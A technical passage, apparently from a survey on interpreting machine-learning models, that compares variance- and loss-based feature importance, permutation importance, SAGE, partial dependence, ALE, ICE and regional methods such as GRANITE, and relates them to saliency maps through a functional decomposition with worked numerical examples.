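The sensitivity game measures how much the features change the predictions, while the risk game measures how much they reduce the loss. Suppose F = x1, where feature 1 has mean zero and variance 1, and Y is mean-zero noise independent of it. In the sensitivity game, feature 1 has an importance of 1 because it causes all the variation in the predictions. In the risk game with squared error, its importance is −1 because always predicting zero would reduce the loss by 1.

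### Dividing the variance among the components

If the features are independent, the components are uncorrelated, so the variance of F_S is the sum of the variances of the components inside S. The Möbius coefficient m(S) of the sensitivity game is therefore the variance of f_S.

In the running example, F = x1 + x2 + x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3, let each feature have mean 0 and variance 1. Each of the five components then has variance 1, and the predictions have variance 5. All eight values of v match those of the local game at (1,1,1).

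Several measures from sensitivity analysis, which studies how uncertain inputs affect a system's output, are sums of these variances. The last column gives their values for features 1 and 2 together.

| Measure | Variances it adds up | Place in the scheme | Value for {1,2} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed Sobol′ index | sets inside S | pure joint effect | 3 |
| Total Sobol′ index | sets with a feature in S | full joint effect | 4 |
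| Superset measure | sets that contain all of S | full interaction effect | 2 |
| H-statistic | S alone, divided by the variance of F_S | pure interaction effect, rescaled | 1/3 |

The rescaling in Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic can make a trivial interaction look strong. For F = 10x3 + 0.1x1x2, the H-statistic of features 1 and 2 is 1, although their interaction contributes only 0.01 to F's variance of 100.01.

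The partial effect of a single feature is Owen's measure from 2014, now called the Shapley effect. Because variances cannot be negative, the Shapley effect always lies between the closed and total Sobol′ indices. For feature 1 in the example, the closed index is 1, the Shapley effect is 1.83 and the total index is 3.

Unlike local effects, these variances cannot cancel each other out. For F = x1x2 − x1x3, all three local scores of feature 1 were zero at (1,1,1), but its total Sobol′ index is 2. With independent features, a total index of zero means the model's predictions do not depend on the feature. However, a variance does not show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction.

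Herbinger and colleagues give the gap between the total and closed indices a concrete meaning. With independent features, the gap for one feature is the mean squared difference between its full and pure effects on individual predictions. (They state the result for the sum over all features.)

### What correlation adds

When features are correlated, the components can be correlated too. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the Möbius coefficient then becomes

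m(S) = Var[f_S] + Σ cov(f_L, f_L′), summing over all ordered pairs of different sets L and L′ whose union is S.

The covariances can make m(S) negative, and can make it nonzero even when the model has no interaction. Take F = x1 + x2, where both features have variance 1 and their correlation is −0.9. The terms mostly offset each other, so the variance of F is only 0.2. For the risk game, assume squared error and a perfect model, so that Y = F.

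| Game and removal rule | Pure effect (each feature) | Shapley value (each) | Full effect (each) | m(12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, marginal | 1 | 0.1 | −0.8 | −1.8 |
| Sensitivity, conditional | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Risk, marginal | −0.8 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Risk, conditional | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

Under marginal removal, the features look redundant when we measure importance by variance and synergistic when we measure it by loss. The model only adds the features up, so its marginal components contain no interaction. The apparent redundancy and synergy arise when we take the variance or the loss of the components' sum.

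The negative pure effects in the third row arise because the reduced prediction from feature 1 alone is x1, which varies far more than the outcome. Predicting x1 gives a loss of 1, compared with 0.2 for always predicting zero.

The two conditional rows are identical. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that the two games have the same Shapley values under conditional removal if the loss is squared error and the model predicts the true average outcome for every input. The paper describes this as the only case in which the values coincide. The four Shapley values in the table agree simply because the features are interchangeable and have to share a total of 0.2.

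### Shapley effects for dependent features

One way to measure importance with dependent features is to score each component of Hooker's generalized decomposition by its covariance with the prediction. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* objects that these scores can be negative, which would rank a feature the model uses below one it ignores. For F = 2x1 − x2 with a correlation of 0.9, x1 scores 2.2 and x2 scores −0.8.

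Owen and Prieur instead use the Shapley value of the sensitivity game with conditional removal, which gives 0.985 and 0.415 in this example. These Shapley effects are never negative, because learning another feature cannot reduce the variance that the conditional average explains. They exist for any model with finite variance, even if some combinations of feature values are impossible. They also stay the same if we replace a feature with an invertible transformation, such as its logarithm.

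The guarantee depends on conditional removal. With marginal removal, the Shapley values for F = 2x1 − x2 are again 2.2 and −0.8.

As in the local game, however, conditional removal gives credit to features the model does not use. If F = x1 and the two features are standard normal with correlation ρ, feature 2 has a Shapley effect of ρ²/2, which is 0.405 when ρ = 0.9.

### Permutation importance averages the loss

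Fumagalli and colleagues classify permutation importance as the full individual effect in the risk game with marginal removal. Their formula averages the model's predictions over replacement values for feature i and then computes the loss of that average. But permutation importance, as defined by Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, computes the loss for each shuffled value and then averages the losses.

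The two methods give different results when, for example, F = x1 = Y, Y has mean 0 and variance 1, and the loss is squared error. Averaging the prediction over feature 1 gives 0, so the expected loss is E[Y²] = 1. Shuffling feature 1 replaces it with a value X̃1 that is independent of Y, so the expected loss is E[(Y − X̃1)²] = 2. The full model has zero loss, so the importance of feature 1 is 1 by the first method and 2 by the second.

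Repeating the shuffle does not remove the difference. Software such as *xplainfi* (2026), a package for the R language, averages the scores over repetitions, which makes the estimate more stable but still averages losses. For squared error, the general relationship is

E[(Y − F(X̃_i, X_−i))²] = E[(Y − F_−i(X))²] + E[Var(F(X̃_i, X_−i) | X_−i)].

The extra term is the variance that the shuffled feature adds to the predictions. If the features are independent and the model predicts the true average outcome, this term equals the full risk effect, and both equal the total Sobol′ index. Permutation importance is then twice the total index for every feature, so both measures rank the features the same way. In *MDA for random forests*, Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021) trace this result to work by Gregorutti.

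Variance and loss can rank features differently when the model is imperfect. Let the target be Y = X1 + X2 and the model be F = x1 + 1.5x2 + 0.5x3, with three independent features of mean 0 and variance 1. The model gives feature 2 too much weight and also uses feature 3, which is noise.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 (noise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full risk effect (loss of the average prediction) | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
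| Permutation importance (average loss) | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The first two features swap ranks. The full risk effect also shows that the model would do better without feature 3, whereas permutation importance scores that feature as irrelevant.

With other losses the gap can be much larger. Ewald and colleagues consider an outcome that is 1 when exactly one of two independent binary features is 1, and a model that always gives the correct outcome probability 1. After feature 1 is shuffled, the model gives the correct outcome probability 0 half the time, so the cross-entropy loss is infinite. Always predicting the average, 1/2, gives a loss of only 0.69.

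Changing the game can repair the classification. If v(S) is the negative average loss at inputs with randomly replaced features, permutation importance is exactly its full individual effect. Sarpong and Commey write the game behind SAGE, a Shapley-based method described below, this way, although SAGE's own algorithm averages the predictions before computing the loss. The choice of measure should depend on the use. Permutation importance suits an engineer who wants to know how much worse the model predicts when a sensor returns plausible but wrong values, and the full risk effect suits someone asking how well the model could predict without the sensor.

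### Conditional importance and differences between packages

Permutation importance also has the usual problem of marginal removal. In an example by Ewald and colleagues, feature 2 is an exact copy of feature 1, neither is related to Y, and F = x1 − x2. The prediction is always zero on real data, but the permutation importance of feature 1 is 2 because shuffling breaks the equality between the two features.

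Conditional feature importance instead draws the replacement from the feature's distribution given all the other features. In this example the replacement always equals the original value, so the score is zero. Relative feature importance lets the user choose which other features to condition on, so it lies between the two methods. A doctor could use it to ask whether a few cheap biomarkers can replace an expensive one.

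Conditional importance also averages losses rather than predictions. With squared error and a model that predicts the true average outcome, conditional importance is twice the full risk effect, even when the features are correlated. According to *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026), errors in the fitted model affect conditional importance in proportion to their size but affect SAGE in proportion to their square, so small errors distort conditional importance more than SAGE.

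Bénard and colleagues found three definitions of "permutation importance" for random forests in widely used packages. The Python library scikit-learn measures the error of the whole forest on separate test data. The R package ranger measures the error of each tree on the rows left out of its training sample, then averages over trees. A third version uses the left-out rows but measures the error of the forest. The three converge to different values as the data grow, and can rank the features differently. When features are correlated, the limits include a term that is unrelated to the Sobol′ indices and grows with the dependence between features.

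### SAGE

SAGE, short for Shapley additive global importance, is the Shapley value of the risk game. Covert and colleagues define it with conditional removal but use marginal removal in practice. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick a random row of data and a random order of the features. Start with the loss of the average prediction.
2. Reveal the row's features one at a time in that order. After each step, fill in the hidden features with sampled values, average the model's predictions and compute the loss.
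3. Credit each feature with the fall in loss when it is revealed, and average these credits over many rows and orders.

SAGE's algorithm averages predictions before computing the loss, so it fits the risk game exactly. It also avoids explaining every row separately. In experiments by Covert and colleagues, computing SHAP values of the loss for each row and averaging them took 100 to 10,000 times as many model evaluations as SAGE.

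Covert and colleagues tested whether the scores of a set of features predict the performance of a model trained on only those features. On five datasets, the correlation for SAGE was between 0.49 and 0.99. It was never more than 0.003 above that of permutation importance, so this test gives little reason to prefer SAGE. Scores from removing one feature and retraining did much worse on three datasets, with correlations of 0.26, −0.04 and −0.45, because the other features could usually make up for the missing one.

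A more convincing use is finding corrupted data. In a bank marketing dataset, Covert and colleagues shifted the month by one or changed the unit of the call duration. Accuracy fell, and a change in SAGE value indicated which feature was corrupted.

### House prices in California

Fumagalli and colleagues used marginal removal to compute the sensitivity game for an XGBoost model, an ensemble of boosted trees, that predicts median house prices in California. Latitude and longitude had strong pure effects and a negative pairwise coefficient, which the researchers interpret as redundancy. Median income had almost no pure effect but a large full effect, which they attribute to higher-order interactions, particularly with latitude and longitude.

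The finding about income holds even though the features are correlated. Under marginal removal, a feature with no pure effect has a constant main effect. If it also had no interactions, the model would not depend on it, and its full effect would be zero. Income's large full effect must therefore come from interactions in the model.

Redundancy between latitude and longitude is harder to establish. The variance of their interaction component cannot be negative, so a negative coefficient must come from covariances. Predicted prices fall towards the north and the east, but places further north tend to be further west because California runs from north-west to south-east. The two main effects therefore partly offset each other, as in the first row of the table for F = x1 + x2, but this does not mean that one coordinate can replace the other.

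Results for a neural network on the same data fit this explanation. In the risk game with marginal removal, latitude and longitude both had negative pure effects and their pairwise coefficient was strongly positive, as in the third row of that table. Fumagalli and colleagues explain that the network predicts worse when given only one coordinate, and they advise caution with pure risk effects under marginal or baseline removal. Their reading of the positive coefficient as a sign that exact location matters is plausible, but offsetting main effects alone could produce the same signs.

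### When pure and full importance disagree

A feature with little pure importance but a large full importance should not be dropped, and a plot of its average effect will hide most of its influence on the predictions. In the bike rental model of Herbinger and colleagues, whether a day is a working day matters only through interactions, so its closed Sobol′ index is near zero but its total index is not. The superset measure for pairs can identify which features the working-day feature interacts with. Splitting the data into working and non-working days then makes the importance scores easier to interpret, and the next section covers this approach.

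This reading is safe for independent features or for the sensitivity game with marginal removal. Under conditional removal, the additive model F = x1 + x2 also had a tiny pure effect and a larger full effect, because its features offset each other. If the features are correlated, a user should therefore compare marginal and conditional scores before concluding that the model contains an interaction.

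The opposite pattern, a large pure importance and a small full importance under conditional removal, usually means that other features carry the same information. The user can then drop one of these features with little loss, but not all of them. Bénard and colleagues point out that whether to keep one or both of two strongly correlated, influential features depends on the goal. Someone building a compact model should keep one, while someone studying the underlying process should keep both. For the same reason, Sarpong and Commey warn against treating global Shapley scores as a rule for selecting features.

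A feature with zero importance in the risk game can still be related to the outcome. Ewald and colleagues give an example in which feature 2 determines the average outcome and feature 1 determines only the outcome's spread. The best model under squared error ignores feature 1, so every score based on replacing that feature's values is zero, even though feature 1 shows how uncertain each prediction is.

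## Feature-effect plots and the regions where they agree

Feature-effect plots draw a model's output as a curve over a feature's range. They can show that bike rentals peak in the morning and evening rush hours, which a single importance score for the hour of the day cannot. Analysts mostly use partial dependence plots, M plots, accumulated local effects plots and individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. If features interact or are correlated, these plots can show different curves for the same feature and model.

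### Partial dependence plots and M plots

To draw a partial dependence plot, we set feature i to the same value in every row, leave the other features unchanged, and average the predictions. Repeating this for many values gives the curve E[F(x_i, X_−i)], which is the reduced prediction F_i under marginal removal. Subtracting the average prediction F_∅ centres the plot and leaves the main effect f_i, which is the feature's pure marginal effect. Some authors subtract the curve's own average instead. With correlated features, this can shift the curve up or down, but it doesn't change the curve's shape.

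An M plot averages predictions only over rows where feature i is close to the chosen value. Its height is E[F(X) | X_i = x_i], so after centring it shows the pure conditional effect. Confusingly, the M stands for "marginal". Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, explains that ignoring the other features amounts to working with the marginal distribution of the outcome and the plotted feature. Some software also uses "marginal plot" for partial dependence.

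Each plot has the weaknesses of its removal rule. Apley simulated 200 points close to the line x2 = x1, with the outcome X1 + X2², and fitted a regression tree with 100 leaves. The partial dependence plots were badly wrong at low values because they relied on predictions for combinations of x1 and x2 absent from the data. The M plots for x1 and x2 looked almost the same because each curve mixed the effects of both features.

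### Accumulated local effects

Apley's alternative, the accumulated local effects (ALE) plot, moves each row only a short distance:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals with equal numbers of rows.
2. For each row, predict with the feature at the upper end of its interval and again at the lower end, and take the difference.
3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, then shift the curve so that its average is zero.

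For a smooth model and very narrow intervals, the result is

ALE_i(x_i) = ∫ E[∂F/∂x_i | X_i = z] dz − constant, integrating from the feature's lowest value up to x_i.

Like the M plot, the ALE plot uses only realistic inputs. But it holds the other features fixed when taking each difference, so their effects cancel out. In Apley's simulation, the ALE plots were close to the true effects. They stayed close in all 50 repetitions with a neural network and noisy outcomes, while many partial dependence plots were too inaccurate to be useful.

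The table compares the curves for feature 1 in two earlier examples, where both features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.5. Each curve averages zero.

| Curve for feature 1 | F = x1 + x2 | F = x1x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | x1 | 0 |
| M plot | 1.5x1 | 0.5(x1² − 1) |
| ALE | x1 | 0.25(x1² − 1) |
| Hooker's main effect | x1 | 0.4(x1² − 1) |

For the product, the slope in the direction of x1 is x2. Its average given x1 is 0.5x1, which accumulates to 0.25x1². (Apley's paper prints twice this value, but its own definition gives the one in the table.)

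ALE fits only loosely into the scheme of pure, partial and full effects. Taking the derivative removes every component that does not contain feature i, as the scheme requires, but ALE then averages slopes, whereas the removal rules average predictions. The M plot for the product has a slope of x1, twice that of the ALE curve, because it also includes the tendency of x2 to rise with x1. In general, ALE does not equal F_i − F_∅ under any of the three removal rules. When the features are independent, ALE equals centred partial dependence.

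Apley proves that ALE has its own decomposition, in which the model is the sum of its ALE effects of all orders and an ALE interaction has no ALE main effects. For the product, the interaction is x1x2 − 0.25(x1² + x2²). Its slope in x1 is x2 − 0.5x1, which averages to zero at any fixed x1. Hooker's decomposition requires the interaction's values, rather than its slopes, to average to zero at any fixed x1.

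ALE also needs less computation than partial dependence. An ALE curve takes two predictions per row, regardless of the number of intervals, while a partial dependence curve takes one prediction per row for each point. With 50 points per feature, partial dependence needs 25 times as many predictions for one feature and 625 times as many for a pair. On census data for 30,162 people, Apley computed an ALE curve in about 9 seconds and a partial dependence curve in about 9 minutes. The two plots looked nearly identical on these data, so ALE's only advantage there was speed.

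Readers should not interpret an interaction plot without the main effects. In the census model, the ALE interaction between age and working hours fell by 0.5 as a 75-year-old's week went from 35 to 80 hours. But with the main effect of hours included, the predicted log odds of a high income rose by about 0.6 over the same range.

### Individual curves behind the average

A partial dependence plot can be flat even though the feature has a strong effect on every prediction. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, simulated an outcome whose slope in x2 is −5 when x3 is negative and 5 otherwise. The partial dependence plot of a boosted model fitted to these data suggested that x2 hardly mattered.

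They remedy this by drawing one curve for each row. An ICE curve shows F(z, x_−i) as z runs over the range of feature i, with the row's other features fixed. Averaging the ICE curves gives the partial dependence curve. In the simulation, the ICE plot showed one bundle of rising lines and another of falling lines.

ICE curves start at different heights, which makes their shapes hard to compare, so Goldstein and colleagues also subtract each curve's value at a reference point x*. The centred curve is

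F(z, x_−i) − F(x*, x_−i),

which is the full effect of feature i under baseline removal, with x* as the baseline. If we subtract the curve's average over the data instead, we get the full effect under marginal removal. Later work on regions uses this second version, because it differs from centred partial dependence only by interactions.

In a random forest for Boston house prices, the partial dependence on the age of homes was nearly flat. But the centred ICE curves spread apart by up to about 14% of the range of prices. Colouring the curves by the number of rooms suggested that they spread because predicted prices tended to rise with age in areas with larger homes and to fall with age elsewhere.

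### From partial dependence to SHAP

Hiabu, Meyer and Wright connect these plots to SHAP in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*. Under marginal removal, the main effect in a feature's SHAP value φ_i is its centred partial dependence. With PD_i for the curve before centring, this gives

φ_i(x) = PD_i(x_i) − f_∅ + Σ f_S(x_S)/|S|, summing over all interactions S that contain i.

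A SHAP dependence plot draws one dot per row, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. If the feature has no interactions, all the dots lie on the centred partial dependence curve. Otherwise, a dot's vertical distance from the curve is the feature's total share of the interaction effects for that row.

Hiabu et al. give an example in which the SHAP value is zero but the main effect is not. Let F = x1 + x2 + 2x1x2, where the features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.3. At the input (1, −0.7), the main effect of feature 1 is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the interaction is −1.4 + 0.6 = −0.8. The SHAP value is the main effect plus half of the interaction, which is 0. The mean-centred ICE curve shows the full effect, which includes the whole interaction and is −0.4. An analyst could therefore report a positive effect, no effect or a negative effect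 for the same feature at the same input.

The paper concludes that local explanations cannot be meaningful for correlated features unless they list all the interactions. This seems too strong, since a SHAP value of zero is still a correct total when effects cancel out, and plotting the components separately shows which effects did so.

Listing all components is feasible for ensembles of small trees, because a tree creates interactions only among the features it uses. If a model has two trees, one using features 1 and 2 and the other features 3, 4 and 5, the calculation needs 10 marginal averages instead of 31. The paper provides software for boosted trees and for random planted forests, a related model.

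We can also use the components to remove a protected feature, such as gender, from a trained model. Dropping every component that contains gender leaves the joint partial dependence function of all the other features. If gender influences the other features but they don't influence it, this function estimates the average outcome when we set those features by intervention. The corrected prediction then uses no information about gender, even indirectly. Retraining without gender doesn't guarantee this, because the new model can use correlated features as proxies for gender.

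### Two sources of disagreement

GRANITE, the regional method from 2026 by Herbinger and colleagues, starts from two theorems about why explanations differ. The first, which came up in the discussion of pure and full effects, holds the removal rule fixed and shows that only interactions can separate pure, partial and full effects. The second holds the treatment of interactions fixed and compares conditional with marginal removal. For local explanations, the difference between the two is the effect, of the same type, in a game with the values

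δ_S(x) = E[(w − 1) F(x_S, X_−S)].

Here w is the ratio of the removed features' conditional density, given the kept features, to their marginal density. If the removed and kept features are independent, w equals 1 everywhere and the difference is zero.

The paper's example is F = 3x1x2 + x3 + 2x4. Feature 1 is standard normal, and features 2 and 3 are each −1 or 1 with equal probability. Feature 4 is normal with mean x3 and variance 1. All other pairs of features are independent.

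The average prediction is zero, so the effects of feature 4 follow quickly:

- Under marginal removal, the pure and full effects are both 2x4, because feature 4 enters the formula only through that term and has a mean of zero.
- The pure conditional effect also includes what x4 reveals about feature 3. Bayes' rule gives E[X3 | X4 = x4] = tanh(x4), an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, so the effect is 2x4 + tanh(x4).
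- For the full conditional effect, we remove feature 4 while the others stay known. Its expected value is then x3, and the prediction changes by 2x4 − 2x3 = 2(x4 − x3).

The table adds feature 1 and shows what happens when we restrict the data to one value of feature 2 or feature 3.

| Effect | Feature 1, all data | Feature 1, only x2 = 1 | Feature 4, all data | Feature 4, only x3 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
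| Pure marginal | 0 | 3x1 | 2x4 | 2(x4 − 1) |
| Full marginal | 3x1x2 | 3x1 | 2x4 | 2(x4 − 1) |
| Pure conditional | 0 | 3x1 | 2x4 + tanh(x4) | 2(x4 − 1) |
| Full conditional | 3x1x2 | 3x1 | 2(x4 − x3) | 2(x4 − 1) |

At x3 = x4 = 1, the four scores for feature 4 across all the data are 2, 2, 2.76 and 0. Within the region x3 = 1, all four definitions agree.

The GRANITE paper's table gives 2x4 + E[X3 | X4 = x4] for both conditional effects of feature 4, but the correct pure and full effects differ, even though feature 4 interacts with nothing in the formula. By the first theorem, the difference must be an interaction, and the recursion gives f_34 = −2x3 − tanh(x4). This is a spurious interaction of the kind that conditional removal creates for correlated features.

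Splitting on both feature 2 and feature 3 gives four regions. In each, the model is a constant plus 2x4 plus either 3x1 or −3x1, and the remaining features are independent. Features 2 and 3 no longer vary inside a region, so every method gives them a score of zero there. Their influence appears only in the differences between regions. For example, the average prediction is 3 where x3 = 1 and −3 where x3 = −1.

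### How GRANITE finds the regions

GRANITE searches for such regions with a decision tree. The user chooses two explanations to reconcile, such as ICE and partial dependence. The disagreement in a region is the difference between the two scores, squared or in absolute value, summed over the features and averaged over the region's rows. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. For each feature i, make a table of predictions for all pairs of rows, taking feature i from one row and the other features from the second.
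2. For every feature and up to 39 thresholds, divide the rows into two groups and compute the disagreement in each. Keep the split with the smallest total.
3. Repeat within each group until the tree reaches its maximum depth, a group has fewer than 40 rows, or little disagreement remains.
4. Work back up the tree and undo any split that reduces the disagreement by less than a set penalty for each extra region.

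The tables from the first step provide all the averages that marginal removal requires. Averaging over the second row, with the value of feature i fixed, gives F_i for the pure effect. Averaging over the value of feature i, with the other features fixed, gives F_−i for the full effect. For a smaller region, we average over fewer entries of the same tables, so the search makes no further calls to the model. For conditional removal, GRANITE averages only over rows with similar values of the kept features.

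With N rows and d features, the first step takes dN² predictions, or ten million for 1,000 rows and ten features. The researchers report that this took no more than ten seconds for 1,000 rows and 30 features, using a simple simulated model. Search time grows with d²N² times the number of thresholds, and in the worst case it doubles with each level of the tree. GRANITE usually compares pure with full effects because partial effects would need many more subsets. Reducing the gap between pure and full effects also tends to bring the partial effects closer.

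### Bike rentals on working days and weekends

Herbinger and colleagues tested GRANITE on about 17,000 hourly records from a bike-sharing system, with ten features describing the time and the weather. For a boosted model, the ICE curves for the hour of the day differed greatly from their average. GRANITE split the data into three regions by working day and hour. Rentals peaked in the rush hours on working days and in the afternoon on other days. In the early hours of working days, the curves for all the features were flat.

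The researchers then repeated the search with boosted trees, a neural network and a random forest. They learned the regions on training data and measured the disagreement on test data. The table shows how much of the original disagreement remained, as a range across the three models.

| Explanations compared | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE and partial dependence | 26–30% | 10–12% | 3–4% |
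| Permutation importance and pure risk effect | 36–42% | 12–16% | 3–6% |
| M plot and partial dependence | 36–37% | 15–18% | 11–16% |
| Conditional and permutation importance | 21–26% | 6–10% | 2–5% |

The table's first two rows concern interactions, and the last two concern dependence between features. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight regions, so a few splits remove most of the disagreement. The percentages slightly overstate the result. If the differences are squared, as in much of the paper's theory, a remainder of 4% means that a typical gap is still one-fifth of its original size. GRANITE searched for regions separately for each comparison, so the table does not show that all these explanations agree in one set of regions.

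The working-day feature shows how regions can resolve a disagreement between importance scores. Permutation importance ranked the feature second. Conditional importance assigned it no importance because the day of the week and the holiday feature together determine whether a day is a working day. Within GRANITE's regions, both methods assigned it no importance. An analyst who looked only at the regional scores could wrongly conclude that the feature is irrelevant, although the tree used it to define the regions.

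Agreement between methods is also limited as evidence. *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a tool for visually comparing SHAP and LIME explanations, treats agreement as a sign that a pattern is not an artefact of one technique, but not as proof that the learned relationship is correct. Agreement inside GRANITE's regions is even weaker evidence, because the algorithm chose the regions to produce it. This agreement is useful because a simple curve then describes the model's behaviour in that region more accurately.

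### Earlier regional methods

GRANITE generalises several older methods. ICE plots become cluttered when there are many rows, so *VINE* (2019) groups curves with similar slopes and then looks for a simple rule to describe each group. Because the grouping comes first, the rules can overlap or describe the groups poorly.

Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, showed this problem in a simulation where the slope of x2 depends on features 1 and 3. When set to find two groups, VINE correctly separated the curves by feature 3, which has the stronger influence. When set to find five, it produced mixed groups whose averages represented their members badly. REPID avoids this by growing a tree directly on the other features, choosing each split to make the ICE curves within a region as similar as possible. Herbinger et al. prove that the quantity it minimizes contains only interactions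 with the plotted feature.

REPID handles one feature at a time, so two features usually get two different sets of regions. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) introduced GADGET, which finds one set of regions for all the features or for a chosen subset. GADGET also works with ALE and SHAP dependence plots. It requires only that the local effect of a feature is a sum of terms that each involve that feature.

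FD-Trees use marginal removal and can bring any two of partial dependence, SHAP and a full effect into agreement. Transformation trees address feature dependence instead of interactions. They split the data until one chosen feature is nearly independent of the others. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends such subgroups because marginal explanations within them are faithful to both the model and the data.

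| Method | Features handled together | Source of disagreement it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| REPID | one | interactions |
| GADGET | all or a chosen subset | interactions |
| FD-Trees | all | interactions |
| Transformation trees | one | dependence |
| GRANITE | all | either |

REPID is probably enough for a single plot. GADGET is the natural choice for ALE plots, and GRANITE is most useful when the conflict comes from correlated features or involves importance scores.

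### Smooth effects, many regions and memory

Regions work best when a feature's effect changes abruptly with the value of another feature. For F = x1x2 with x2 equal to −1 or 1, one split removes the interaction. If x2 is instead spread evenly between −1 and 1, independently of x1, splitting its range into two equal parts leaves a quarter of the squared disagreement, and splitting it into four leaves a sixteenth. No finite number of splits removes all of the disagreement, and every split adds another set of plots to read.

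The number of plots grows quickly. For a neural network that predicts the position of a robot arm from eight joint angles, GRANITE found eight regions, which gave 64 curves. Herbinger and colleagues then let the explanation include pairwise interactions and used the splits only to reduce interactions among three or more features. Four regions were enough, although some pairs still had large differences between their pure and full effects. The interaction between one pair of joints had opposite signs in two of the regions, which revealed an interaction among at least three features.

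The memory needed for GRANITE's tables of predictions also grows with the square of the number of rows. The bike data has about 14,000 training rows, so complete tables for ten features would hold almost two billion numbers. The researchers therefore searched for regions using samples of 1,000 to 2,000 rows. These samples gave reasonable regions, but the paper does not establish how large a sample should be. Once the regions are fixed, each needs tables only for its own rows, so the final plots can use the whole test set.

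## What the decomposition shows about saliency maps

A saliency map colours each pixel or region of an image by a score for how much it influenced a classifier's output. Some methods compute the scores by removing parts of the image and running the network again. Others use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each pixel changes. Removal maps directly display the pure and full effects described in earlier sections. Gradient maps are harder to fit into the decomposition because they depend on details of the model that the components at one input leave out.

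### Maps made by removing pixels

Occlusion covers part of the image with a fixed colour, so it measures a full effect with baseline removal. Fumagalli and colleagues class it as an individual effect if it covers a single pixel and a joint effect if it covers a larger patch. PredDiff (prediction difference) fills the patch with content that is plausible given the rest of the image and averages over many samples, so it measures a full effect with conditional removal. ArchAttribute keeps only the patch and replaces the rest of the image with a baseline, so it measures a pure joint effect with baseline removal.

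Occlusion and ArchAttribute can therefore disagree, as full and pure effects did for logical OR and AND. If a network recognises a cat from either its face or its tail, occlusion gives both regions a score of zero and ArchAttribute gives both a high score. If the network needs both regions, the scores are reversed.

PredDiff's inputs look more natural than those of the other two methods, but conditional full effects shrink when other features carry the same information. Neighbouring pixels nearly determine a single pixel, so larger patches give more informative scores.

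In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) object that patch occlusion gives every pixel in a patch the score of the whole patch. A pixel can then get credit for an interaction that involves only its neighbours. This is a good reason not to read such a map pixel by pixel, but the score is still correct for the patch.

### Sensitivity is not a share of the prediction

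The simplest gradient map shows |∂F/∂x_i|, the absolute slope of the class score with respect to each pixel. One backward pass gives the slopes for all pixels, whereas occlusion needs a new prediction for every patch. As in ALE plots, taking the slope leaves only the components that contain pixel i, but the map depends on the slopes of those components rather than their values.

Three small examples with a baseline of 0 show the difference:

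- F = 5x1 has a slope of 5 at x1 = 0, but the feature has no effect there because it equals its baseline.
- F = min(x1, 1) has a slope of 0 at x1 = 2, although the feature raised the output from 0 to 1.
- Measuring brightness from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides every slope by 255 and leaves every effect unchanged.

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) examines what a score of zero means for different methods and distinguishes three ways a model can ignore a feature. The model may not depend on the feature anywhere, it may not depend on it near the explained input, or it may only have a slope of zero in that feature at the input. Each condition implies the next, but not the reverse. A zero in a gradient map establishes only the last, so the network may still depend on the pixel.

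When a network outputs a probability p through a logistic function, its gradient map becomes fainter as the prediction becomes more confident. The slope of p with respect to the network's internal score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p = 0.5 but only about 0.001 when p = 0.999.

Two other methods turn slopes into contributions by multiplying them by the feature's distance from a baseline b. Gradient×Input uses the slope at the input x:

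(x_i − b_i) · ∂F/∂x_i, usually with b = 0.

Integrated Gradients uses the average slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

(x_i − b_i) · ∫ ∂F/∂x_i (b + t(x − b)) dt, integrating t from 0 to 1.

Raskutti and colleagues compared these methods on ten images of the handwritten digit 0, five that a small network classified most confidently and five least confidently. For the confident predictions, the plain gradient and Gradient×Input almost vanished, but Integrated Gradients still produced large values because the slopes were large partway along the line. Where the slope did not vanish, multiplying by the input removed much of the background noise. They judged the maps by eye and used only one digit, but the results agree with the arithmetic above.

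The plain gradient is the right quantity for finding which tiny changes to the input would move the output most, but it doesn't divide up the prediction.

### Taylor interactions

To compare gradient methods with the decomposition, Deng and colleagues expand the model F as a Taylor series around the baseline b. The series is a constant plus terms such as c(x1 − b1)²(x2 − b2), where the derivatives of F at the baseline determine the coefficient c. A term with one feature is a Taylor independent effect, and a term with several is a Taylor interaction effect.

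Let F = 2x1 + x1² + x1x2 + x1²x2, with a baseline of zero. The main effect of feature 1 is 2x1 + x1², since those terms contain only feature 1, and the interaction is x1x2 + x1²x2, since those terms contain both features.

Deng and colleagues prove that the Taylor terms containing exactly the features in S always add up to the Harsanyi dividend m(S), which is the baseline component f_S at the explained input. This holds because setting the features outside a set T to their baseline values gives every term with one of those features a factor of zero and leaves the other terms unchanged. The terms whose features all lie in T therefore add up to F_T. Only the decomposition that the recursion produces has this property for every T.

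The theorem requires the model to equal its Taylor series. Networks with ReLU units, which output max(0, z), have kinks where no derivative exists, so Deng and colleagues suggest studying smooth approximations instead. Even a smooth model may not equal its Taylor series everywhere. For example, the series of the logistic function around 0 converges only for inputs between −π and π. The components still exist in all these cases, because computing them requires only the model's predictions.

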